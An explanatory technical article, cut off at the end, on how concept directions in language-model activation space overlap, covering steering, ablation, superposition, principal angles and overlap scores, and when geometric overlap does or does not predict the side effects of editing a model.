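# Interference between concept directions in activation space: principal angles, subspace overlap and the side effects of editing a model

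## Concept directions and the edits made with them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal states, and researchers can change its behaviour by changing those numbers while it runs. They look for a direction in the space of internal states that corresponds to one concept or behaviour, such as flattery or a gloomy tone. Then they push the model's state along that direction, or delete the part of the state that lies along it. Neither edit needs retraining, but both tend to change things that the editor meant to leave alone. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered the open-weight model Llama-3-8B towards and away from Openness, one of psychology's Big Five personality traits, and had a second model score the answers from 1 to 5. The version steered towards Openness scored 3.1 points higher on Openness than the other version,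 but 3.5 points lower on Neuroticism, so the largest side effect exceeded the intended effect. Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Extraversion rose along with Openness.

Research on interference between concept directions tries to explain such side effects geometrically. If the directions for two behaviours point partly the same way, an edit to one behaviour should also change the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source behaviour, which an editor sets out to change, from target behaviours, which are any others whose change the editor measures. A side effect is a change in a target behaviour, so "target" here does not have its usual meaning of the thing one aims at.

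### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers, where d is typically a few thousand in the models discussed here. A series of layers then updates these vectors. In the usual picture, which comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each token's vector is a running total called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back in. Part of that computation, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and the rest works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

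An activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It is a point in activation space, which has d axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the residual stream as an example of a representation without a "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture ties a concept to any single coordinate. Researchers therefore search for directions, which may have components along all d axes.

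Later layers read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in two language models, traced one case in which earlier layers write information into a small subspace of the stream and later layers read it from there. Edits to the stream reach later layers in the same way, so a vector added at layer 16 becomes part of the input to layer 17 and, unless something cancels it, to every layer after that.

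### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Most studies find a concept direction by comparing activations on prompts that differ in the concept and in little else. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote each multiple-choice question out twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that displays a behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that displays its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in both versions, subtracted one from the other, and averaged over the whole set of pairs:

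v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here N is the number of pairs, h(xᵢ⁺) is the activation on the version of pair i that shows the behaviour, and h(xᵢ⁻) is the activation on the other version. Computing v this way is called the difference-of-means method. Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector, the concept direction.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, such as the topic and wording of the question. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) had earlier used a single pair of prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise in a single comparison, but it does not remove a difference that recurs in every pair. If the prompts that express openness also sound friendlier, the openness vector will include some friendliness, even if more pairs of the same kind are added.

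The recipe takes little effort and is widely used. Ong and colleagues describe it as standard, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers "persona vectors", which an automated procedure produces starting from only a verbal description of a character trait.

A single direction may not fully describe a behaviour, so some researchers use a small subspace instead. They find it with principal component analysis (PCA), which returns the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applied PCA to the differences from between 5 and 128 pairs of prompts and kept only the first component. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues keep two in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026). They stack the N difference vectors, subtract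 the average difference from each, run PCA on the result, and take the top k components as the columns of a matrix B. These columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the behaviour subspace. They chose k = 2 because it was the smallest rank with any subspace structure to study and because higher ranks brought more collateral change.

Centring the differences before PCA removes their mean, which is the vector that difference of means keeps. If every pair for a behaviour differed by the same vector, difference of means would recover that vector perfectly, but the centred differences would all be zero and PCA would find no direction. Real data are less extreme, but a concept direction and a behaviour subspace from the same prompts can still lie in quite different parts of activation space, so an angle computed for one may not hold for the other.

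### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the user's prompt. Ong and colleagues also added theirs at the prompt tokens, and they multiplied α by a scale factor for each layer so that the same α gives a comparable push at any layer.

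In one demonstration, Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat about eating nothing but dessert. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at layer 13, the model called it a great idea, and when they subtracted the vector, it recommended a balanced diet. Results were less consistent in their multiple-choice tests on the 13B model. The average probability of the answer containing a hallucination (invented information) was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the hallucination vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. For sycophancy the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so subtracting the vector lowered the probability only slightly and adding it did not raise it. Larger multipliers also degraded the text. The team also ran the steered models on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and found no significant change. This suggests that steering did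 little damage to the models' knowledge, but MMLU does not measure changes in personality.

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

h' = (I − BBᵀ)h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Bᵀh lists the activation's k coordinates within the subspace, B turns those coordinates back into a vector in activation space, and the formula subtracts that vector from h. For a single direction v, the formula reduces to h' = h − (v·h)v, where v·h is the inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. Sharma and colleagues put a coefficient in front of BBᵀ so that they can also remove only a fraction of the activation's component in the subspace.

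A two-dimensional example shows how steering and ablation differ. Let v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4). Steering with α = −3 and ablating v both give (0, 4). If h is instead (0, 4), which has no component along v, ablation leaves it unchanged, but the same steering edit moves it to (−3, 4). Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas ablation subtracts each activation's own component along v, so repeating it at the same place has no further effect.

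*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) isolated one direction running from negative to positive sentiment. Ablating that direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying sentences from a standard set of film reviews as positive or negative. Nearly half of the loss came from commas alone, where the model had apparently stored a summary of the sentiment so far.

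### More concepts than dimensions

Directions for different concepts might overlap simply because the space has too few dimensions. A space with d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly represents far more than a few thousand concepts. Several researchers had speculated that networks store the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small trained networks in their 2022 paper on toy models, and later work generally starts from their account of this arrangement, called superposition.

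The simplest example in "Toy Models of Superposition" is a network that must pass five features through a two-dimensional layer and then reconstruct them. Each feature is an input number that stands for a concept. The reconstruction ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is inactive 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

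Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is about 0.31, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. Directions two steps apart are separated by 144° and have a cosine similarity of about −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the inner product of the activation with each direction is 1 for the active feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the neighbours' values, but it reduces the active feature's value to 0.69. Errors are harder to remove when two features are active together, so the arrangement is useful only when features are rare.

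*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much superposition reduces error when two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. A ReLU readout fails only when both are active, so the total expected squared error is 2p². Reserving the dimension for one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected error of p. When p = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the expected error from 0.05 to 0.005.

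When there are more directions than dimensions, some of them must overlap. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors add up to at least n(n − d)/d. For five vectors in two dimensions the minimum is 7.5, which vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon attain. Shi and colleagues also give a lower bound of √[(n − d)/(d(n − 1))] on the largest absolute cosine between any two of the vectors.

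Crowding forces very little overlap on a real model. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the second bound is about 0.015, an angle of just over 89°. The pentagon exaggerates the overlap, because high-dimensional spaces have room for enormous numbers of nearly orthogonal directions. A cosine of 0.3 between two behaviours in a real model therefore needs some explanation besides crowding, and correlation between concepts is the obvious candidate. Shi and colleagues report toy models in which features that tend to occur together help to reconstruct one another, and features that rarely coincide can share opposite directions with little harm. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the entanglement of personality traits to correlations in the training text, which is plausible, though their experiment did not examine that text.

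Overlap between concept directions does not always prevent a concept from being read accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not orthogonal. A vector orthogonal to "happy" can still be used to detect "cat" without error, and a vector orthogonal to "cat" can be used to detect "happy". This method fails in the pentagon, where only the zero vector is orthogonal to the other four directions. Vectors used in this way are called readouts. The inner product of a readout with an activation indicates how strongly a concept or behaviour is present. A common way to get a readout is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier on activations, and use its weights. A readout need not match the direction along which the model stores the concept.

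### The linear representation hypothesis

Everything so far presupposes that concepts correspond to directions at all. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and in symbols it amounts to

h(x) ≈ c₁(x)w₁ + c₂(x)w₂ + … + cₙ(x)wₙ

where wⱼ is the direction of concept j and cⱼ(x) is the strength of that concept in the input x. The concepts themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from concept strengths to the activation, has to be linear. The formula contains two claims, that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that a stronger concept means a longer vector along the same direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues from steering experiments that neither is safe to build on.

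*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, that some features do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. The weak version is hard to refute, but an editor can infer little from it about the next concept or the next model. The survey also separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. A successful probe is evidence for the first claim, but steering depends on the second.

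Many of the papers that Lee and colleagues reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. Comparing behaviours by the angle between their directions also relies on it, so it is best to treat the hypothesis as an assumption that experiments may overturn.

The angle between two concept directions is appealing as a way to predict side effects because it is easy to compute. Its cosine takes one inner product, whereas Ong and colleagues measured side effects directly by generating about 128,000 texts per model and having another model score each text on 67 behaviours. Some researchers already check the cosine before they steer a model, reasoning that similar directions should have similar effects. Does the angle predict what else an edit will change?

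## Principal angles and the overlap score

To test whether the angle predicts side effects, researchers need a definition of "angle" that covers subspaces as well as single directions. For two concept directions represented by unit vectors u and v, cosine similarity is enough, and it equals their inner product, u·v. Its sign matters for steering because adding v to an activation raises the activation's component along u if the cosine is positive and lowers it if the cosine is negative. For ablation, the square of the cosine matters more. If the cosine is 0.3, ablating v removes 0.3² = 9% of the squared length of u, so u keeps about 95% of its length.

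Describing the relative orientation of two planes through the origin generally takes two angles. In three dimensions, the planes always share a line, so one angle is zero and the other is the familiar angle between the planes. In four or more dimensions, both angles can be nonzero.

### Pairing the closest directions

Principal angles extend cosine similarity to subspaces of any rank. Let A and B be two subspaces. Choose a unit vector a₁ in A and a unit vector b₁ in B so that their inner product is as large as possible. That inner product is the cosine of the first principal angle, θ₁. Then consider only the vectors in A that are orthogonal to a₁ and the vectors in B that are orthogonal to b₁, and choose the closest pair again. In general,

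cos θᵢ = max a·b, over unit vectors a in A and b in B with a ⟂ a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁ and b ⟂ b₁, …, bᵢ₋₁

The process stops when the smaller subspace has no directions left, so two planes have two principal angles, while a line and a plane have one. The angles never decrease from one step to the next.

No principal angle exceeds 90°, because replacing a vector b with −b turns a negative inner product into a positive one. Principal angles therefore lose the sign that cosine similarity keeps. *Canonical Variates in Wasserstein Metric Space* (2024) points out that, for single directions, the distance between a and −a is zero. Losing the sign doesn't matter in a study of ablation, which has the same effect for v and −v, but in a study of steering the sign shows whether the target behaviour should go up or down.

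Jordan (1875) described principal angles geometrically in *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions*. Hotelling (1936) arrived at them from statistics in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, while studying how to relate two groups of measurements on the same people, such as mental test scores and physical measurements. His method finds a weighted sum of each group such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next such pair among sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. He named the resulting values canonical correlations and showed that they are the cosines of the angles between two flat spaces.

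The recursive definition would be awkward to apply directly in 4,096 dimensions. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, gave a much quicker route. Let A and B now also stand for matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The matrix

M = AᵀB

lists the inner product of every column of A with every column of B. A singular value decomposition writes M as YCZᵀ, where Y and Z have perpendicular unit columns and C is diagonal, with non-negative entries in decreasing order. These entries, the singular values, are the cosines of the principal angles.

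For the proof, we can write every unit vector in the first subspace as Ay and every unit vector in the second as Bz, where y and z are unit vectors. Their inner product is (Ay)ᵀ(Bz) = yᵀMz. The maximum of yᵀMz is the largest singular value of M, and repeating the search with the orthogonality conditions gives the remaining singular values in order. The columns of AY and BZ are the paired directions. For two planes, M is 2 × 2 for any d.

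Choosing a different basis for either subspace changes M but not its singular values, so the principal angles are unique. The paired directions may not be unique, because when two principal angles are equal, many different pairings achieve them. The angles depend on the inner product, which here is the ordinary dot product.

Björck and Golub also warned that computing small angles from their cosines is inaccurate. An angle of 0.01° has a cosine of about 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. They therefore computed small angles from their sines, which are the singular values of (I − AAᵀ)B. The problem arises mainly when comparing two nearly identical subspaces, for instance to check whether a second run reproduced the first.

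### From a list of angles to one number

A study of many behaviour pairs usually needs one number per pair. Sharma and colleagues average the squared cosines:

overlap(A, B) = (1/k)(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) = (1/k)‖AᵀB‖²_F

Here k is the smaller of the two ranks, and ‖AᵀB‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB. This equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the score can be computed without a singular value decomposition. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For two single directions it is the square of their cosine similarity, so a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an overlap of 0.09. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check whether each paper reports the overlap score or the cosine similarity.

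The overlap score is the average share of a random unit vector's squared length that lies in the other subspace, when the vector is drawn from the smaller subspace, or from either one if the ranks are equal. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives a simple case in which each subspace is spanned by some of the axes of a common coordinate system. The sum of squared cosines then equals the number of axes they share. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share three axes have a sum of 3 and a score of 0.3.

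If two subspaces differ in rank, a score of 1 means only that the larger contains the smaller. A concept direction that lies inside a behaviour plane scores 1 against it, although the plane also contains a direction orthogonal to the concept direction. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) defines the distance between two such subspaces as the distance from the smaller one to the nearest subspace of the same rank inside the larger, which is likewise zero whenever the larger contains the smaller.

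Many other summaries are possible. The smallest principal angle describes only the closest pair of directions and the largest only the last pair. The Grassmann distance,

√(θ₁² + … + θₖ²)

with angles in radians, is the length of the shortest path from one subspace to the other through the space of all subspaces of that rank. The chordal distance is √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ). It carries the same information as the overlap score, which equals 1 minus the squared chordal distance divided by k. Ye and Lim list several more and state a theorem that ties them together: any distance between subspaces of equal rank that stays the same when both rotate together must be a function of the principal angles. The summaries differ only in how they combine the same list, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking.

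### Two planes with the same score

Take four dimensions with axes e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄, and let

A = span(e₁, e₂)

B = span(cos 30°·e₁ + sin 30°·e₃, e₄)

The first basis vector of B has an inner product of cos 30° ≈ 0.866 with e₁ and 0 with e₂. The second, e₄, is orthogonal to e₁ and e₂. So AᵀB has one non-zero entry, its singular values are 0.866 and 0, and the principal angles are 30° and 90°. The overlap score is (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375.

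Now let φ ≈ 52.2°, the angle whose squared cosine is 0.375, and tilt both axes of A by φ:

C = span(cos φ·e₁ + sin φ·e₃, cos φ·e₂ + sin φ·e₄)

Both principal angles between A and C are 52.2°, and the overlap score is (0.375 + 0.375)/2 = 0.375 again.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Smallest angle | 30° | 52.2° |
| Largest angle | 90° | 52.2° |
| Grassmann distance | 1.66 | 1.29 |
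| Squared length removed from the closest direction by ablating A | 75% | 37.5% |
| Squared length removed from the farthest direction by ablating A | 0% | 37.5% |

B is closer to A than C is when measured by the smallest angle, but C is closer when measured by either the largest angle or the Grassmann distance. B and C have the same overlap score with A.

The difference matters for ablation. Ablating A deletes the e₁ and e₂ components of every vector. B's closest direction to A, cos 30°·e₁ + sin 30°·e₃, shrinks to sin 30°·e₃, which has half the original length and a quarter of the squared length. B's other basis vector, e₄, does not change. In C, every direction loses exactly 37.5% of its squared length. If a target behaviour depends mainly on one direction in its subspace, a score of 0.375 is therefore compatible with that direction losing three quarters of its squared length or none of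 it.

In Hotelling's terms, A and B are "semi-perpendicular", because one cosine is zero and the other is not, and A and C are "isocline", because the cosines are equal. The limits of averaging have come up in other fields too. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) studied how to decide which of two subspaces a signal comes from, and found that the probability of a mistake depends more on the individual angles than on the chordal distance. *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019) notes that authors often present a single angle between subspaces without explaining its shortcomings. When k = 2, there is little reason not to report both angles.

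### The overlap expected by chance

Is an overlap of 0.05 large? Researchers usually answer by comparing it with the overlap of random subspaces, which is simple to calculate.

If the axes are rotated so that one of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine similarity equals the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because its direction is random, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, which for d = 4,096 is 1/64, or about 0.016. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) reaches the same order of magnitude by treating one vector as the north pole of a sphere and using the fact that most of the sphere's surface lies near the equator.

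*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this distribution as a significance test and reports that over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of zero. In 4,096 dimensions, that means a cosine between −0.047 and 0.047, or an angle within 2.7° of a right angle. The threshold should be higher when searching many pairs for the most similar one. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives how the most extreme angles among many random vectors are distributed. If the directions for 67 behaviours were random, about one of their 2,211 pairs would have a cosine beyond ±0.055.

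For subspaces, hold A fixed and choose B at random, both with rank k. The matrix BBᵀ projects vectors onto B. Since no direction is special, its average over all choices of B must be a multiple of the identity, cI, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. The trace of BBᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is always k and the trace of cI is cd, so c = k/d. Then

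E‖AᵀB‖²_F = E tr(AᵀBBᵀA) = (k/d)·tr(AᵀA) = k²/d

where E denotes the average over random choices of B and tr the trace. Dividing by k gives an expected overlap score of k/d. For k = 2 and d = 4,096 this is about 0.0005. The same argument for unequal ranks gives the larger rank divided by d.

*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves the k/d result and confirms it with random subspaces in 2,048 dimensions. Sharma and colleagues obtained matching values, between 0.0005 and 0.0008, when they replaced their behaviour planes with random ones. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an average principal angle of about 88.7° between random low-rank subspaces in a residual stream of roughly 4,000 dimensions.

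### Why "far above chance" is a weak claim

Because the baseline is so low, even a small overlap can be many times the chance level. An overlap of 0.05 between two planes in 4,096 dimensions is about 100 times chance, but ablating one plane would remove, on average, only 5% of the squared length of a direction in the other. The ratio to chance also grows with d, so the same overlap would be about 200 times chance in a model with 8,192 dimensions, although ablation would still remove only 5% on average.

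The random baseline also assumes that every direction is equally likely, but language-model activations vary far more along some directions than others, and PCA picks out high-variance directions by design. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference vectors for all behaviours lay in the same 50-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation space. Two random planes within that subspace would have an expected overlap of 2/50 = 0.04, about 80 times the random baseline, even if the two behaviours had no special relation. An overlap above the baseline therefore shows that the subspaces are not uniformly random, but it does not show that the behaviours are related.

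*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) illustrates the problem with real measurements. The study extracted rank-4 subspaces for a model's persona in four domains, including medicine and finance, and found an average overlap of 0.513 across the six pairs of domains. With d = 5,120 the chance level is 0.00078, so persona subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones. But the same procedure gave 0.801 for contrasts in style and 0.455 for contrasts in topic, which are also hundreds of times the chance level. A permutation test, which shuffled the labels of the subspaces and recomputed the gap, supported the claim that persona overlaps more across domains than topic does (p = 0.0017), but not the claim that it overlaps more than style does (p = 0.9885).

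The comparison with style and topic is much more informative than the factor of 657. A good baseline for two behaviours would likewise be a set of unrelated contrasts from the same model and layer, with prompts in the same format. If those also overlap at 0.3, an overlap of 0.3 between flattery and dishonesty is no evidence of a special connection.

### Choices that affect the estimate

An overlap score compares two estimated subspaces, and the estimates depend on decisions that researchers make before they compute any angle.

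The overlap score depends on the rank k, the number of PCA directions kept for each behaviour. If two behaviours share one direction, are otherwise orthogonal, and PCA puts the shared direction first for both, the overlap is 1 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.33 at k = 3. If they instead have the same top two directions in opposite order, the overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. Each of these ranks is a valid choice, so a conclusion that holds at only one rank deserves suspicion.

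If two components explain nearly the same amount of variance, a slightly different set of prompts can swap their order or mix them. Sharma and colleagues found that the leading components in their data were not well separated, which is one of their reasons for comparing planes instead of single directions. The plane spanned by the first two components stays the same when its basis vectors rotate within it, though it does change if the second and third components swap.

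A subspace built directly from a few concept directions can also be unreliable when those directions are nearly parallel, even if each is fairly accurate. Björck and Golub derived a bound on how far principal angles can move when the input vectors contain errors, and the bound is loose for nearly parallel vectors. For example, if two unit vectors are 5° apart, the plane's second direction depends only on the part of the second vector that is perpendicular to the first, which has length sin 5° ≈ 0.087. An error of length 0.05 in the second vector, at right angles to the plane, would tilt that direction by about 30°.

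Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the activations that separate two behaviours at layer 10 may not separate them at layer 25. In the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, overlap was generally higher in the middle and later layers than in the early ones. An overlap score describes a pair of behaviours at a particular layer, and an average over all layers can hide the score at the layer an editor plans to change.

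The token position at which activations are recorded affects what else they contain. Sharma and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers with a one-word verdict, where information about the coming word is likely to be prominent. If two behaviours use the same pair of possible answers, their subspaces may overlap because of those answers rather than anything specific to the behaviours. Sharma and colleagues therefore removed the directions most correlated with the model's choice before measuring overlap.

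The choice of prompts can raise or lower the estimated overlap. Using the same baseline for two behaviours inflates it. Suppose a researcher averages the activations from a set of neutral prompts to get c, then subtracts c from the average activations a and b for two behaviours. If a, b and c are orthogonal and of equal length, the differences a − c and b − c have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain −c. Using pairs of prompts matched separately for each behaviour reduces this problem, although a template shared by all the pairs can bring it back.

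Noise in the estimated directions lowers the overlap score. If each estimate is a true unit vector plus independent random noise of length s, the expected cosine between two estimates is roughly the true cosine divided by 1 + s². With s = 1, a true cosine of 0.6 appears as about 0.3, and the overlap score falls from 0.36 to about 0.09. Using more prompts reduces s. A researcher can gauge the effect of noise by estimating the same behaviour's direction from each half of the prompts and computing the overlap between the two estimates. If that overlap is only 0.4, a score of 0.3 with another behaviour is high.

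## Why overlap should cause side effects, and where the argument can fail

An overlap score describes two sets of vectors, whereas a side effect is a change in what the model does. Predicting one from the other takes an argument with four premises, which researchers often leave unstated:

1. Each behaviour has a direction in activation space, and an activation's component along it gives the strength of the behaviour.
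2. The model reads a behaviour along the same direction in which an edit writes it.
3. Later layers pass the change on without mixing directions.
4. The behaviour changes in proportion to the reading.

If all four hold, steering behaviour A changes behaviour B in proportion to the cosine similarity of their directions. Orthogonal directions then produce no side effects, and A affects B exactly as much as B affects A. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes similar reasoning as the theoretical support for steering, but it defines "orthogonal" using an inner product that may differ from the ordinary dot product.

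The first premise is the linear representation hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues note that whether researchers find concept directions depends on the model, the dataset and the feature. The fourth premise is roughly right for moderate edits. Ong and colleagues varied steering strength within ranges that left the text intact and found only minor departures from a straight line. The second and third premises can fail even in a perfectly linear model.

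### The effect on a readout at one layer

Let w be the readout for behaviour B, so that the reading is w·h. Steering behaviour A replaces h with h + αv, and the reading changes by

w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v)

The activation h cancels, so the change is the same for every prompt and token. If w is also B's concept direction, as the second premise requires, then w·v is the cosine similarity of the two directions. If the cosine is 0.3, adding a vector of length 10 along A's direction raises A's reading by 10 and B's by 3.

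Ablating v instead changes the reading by

w·(h − (v·h)v) − w·h = −(w·v)(v·h)

The effect of ablating v on B's reading depends on the activation h. If h has a component of 10 along v and w·v is 0.3, the reading falls by 3. If the component is −10, the reading rises by 3, and if it is zero, the reading doesn't change, however large the cosine. Ablation can therefore affect B strongly on prompts that express A and not at all on other prompts. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel when averaged across prompts.

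For subspaces, let the columns of the matrix A span the subspace that an editor ablates, and let w be a unit vector in the subspace B of the other behaviour. The reading changes by −(Aᵀw)·(Aᵀh). An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the length of Aᵀw is at most the cosine of the smallest principal angle, θ₁. Therefore

|change in reading| ≤ cos θ₁ · ‖Aᵀh‖

where ‖Aᵀh‖ is the length of the activation's component in A. For steering along any unit vector in A, the corresponding bound is |α| cos θ₁.

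The two pairs of planes in the previous section had the same overlap score but different smallest angles, so their bounds are 0.87 and 0.61 times ‖Aᵀh‖. The bound is a worst case, which fits Sharma and colleagues' view that overlap helps identify where side effects are possible but not how large they will be. It also assumes that the readout w lies inside B. If part of w lies outside B, ablating A can change the reading even when A and B are orthogonal.

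### Writing and reading along different directions

Some small networks satisfy the second premise by construction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text, and then to reconstruct the list. Each word i has a single vector wᵢ, which the network uses both to write the word into the compressed state and to read it back. Before the ReLU, the reading for word i is

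‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where fⱼ is 1 if word j appears and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is a constant. Switching on "December" raises the reading for "Christmas" by exactly the inner product of their vectors, and switching on "Christmas" raises the reading for "December" by the same amount.

A language model has no such constraint, so its readouts can differ from its concept directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "matched-representation" for the special case in which the two agree at the model's output, meaning that the same unit vector describes a concept in both the model's representations of contexts and the output vectors of words.

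A two-dimensional example shows what a mismatch can do. Let the concept directions and readouts be

v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8)

w_A = (1, −0.75), w_B = (0.5, 0.875)

Each readout responds to its own direction with strength 1, since w_A·v_A = w_B·v_B = 1. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.6, so the four-premise argument predicts that a push of length 2 along either direction will change the other behaviour's reading by 1.2. The actual changes are:

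| Push of length 2 along | Change in A's reading | Change in B's reading |
|---|---|---|
| v_A | 2 | 1 |
| v_B | 0 | 2 |

Steering A changes B, but steering B does not change A. The two effects can differ because the first depends on w_B·v_A and the second on w_A·v_B, which are inner products of different pairs of vectors. No symmetric score computed from v_A and v_B alone, such as cosine similarity or the overlap score, can predict both results. The cosine between the two readouts does not predict them either, since it is about −0.12, which would suggest a small effect in the opposite direction. Ong and colleagues found many one-way effects in real models, as well as effects of opposite sign.

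Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, draw the same distinction for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct an activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that writes it back. Overlap between decoder vectors is symmetric, but feature j's influence on the detection of feature i depends on the inner product of i's encoder vector with j's decoder vector, which can differ from the inner product of j's encoder vector with i's decoder vector. Their analysis also suggests why overlap may persist. If the encoder must reuse the decoder's unit vectors and has no bias term, training pushes features that are active together towards orthogonality. Separate encoder vectors reduce that pressure, so the network can keep the overlap.

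### Why a trained probe differs from a difference of means

Simple data can produce the readout (1, −0.75). Suppose activations with and without behaviour A differ on average by (1, 0), and within each group each coordinate has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.75. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. But it is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.75 times the second coordinate cancels some of that noise. The variance of the score drops from 1 to 0.44, while the gap between the group averages stays at 1.

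This is Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that maximises the variance between groups relative to the variance within them:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Unlike the difference of means, a good probe discounts other variation within the groups. In this example, the probe scaled to unit length is (0.8, −0.6). Steering along it would therefore lower the second coordinate, although that coordinate is unrelated to the behaviour on average.

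The formula also limits which asymmetries probes can explain. If each readout equals Σ⁻¹ times its own concept direction and both behaviours have the same Σ, then w_B·v_A and w_A·v_B are equal. Rescaling the readouts, as in the example above, can make the two effects differ in size but not in sign. Opposite signs would require different covariances for the two behaviours or some other cause, such as processing in later layers.

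Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the difference in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, they computed a series of directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. A small λ applies nearly the full covariance adjustment, and a large λ gives almost exactly the difference of means. They tested each direction as both a probe and a steering vector. To compare steering effects, they used strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

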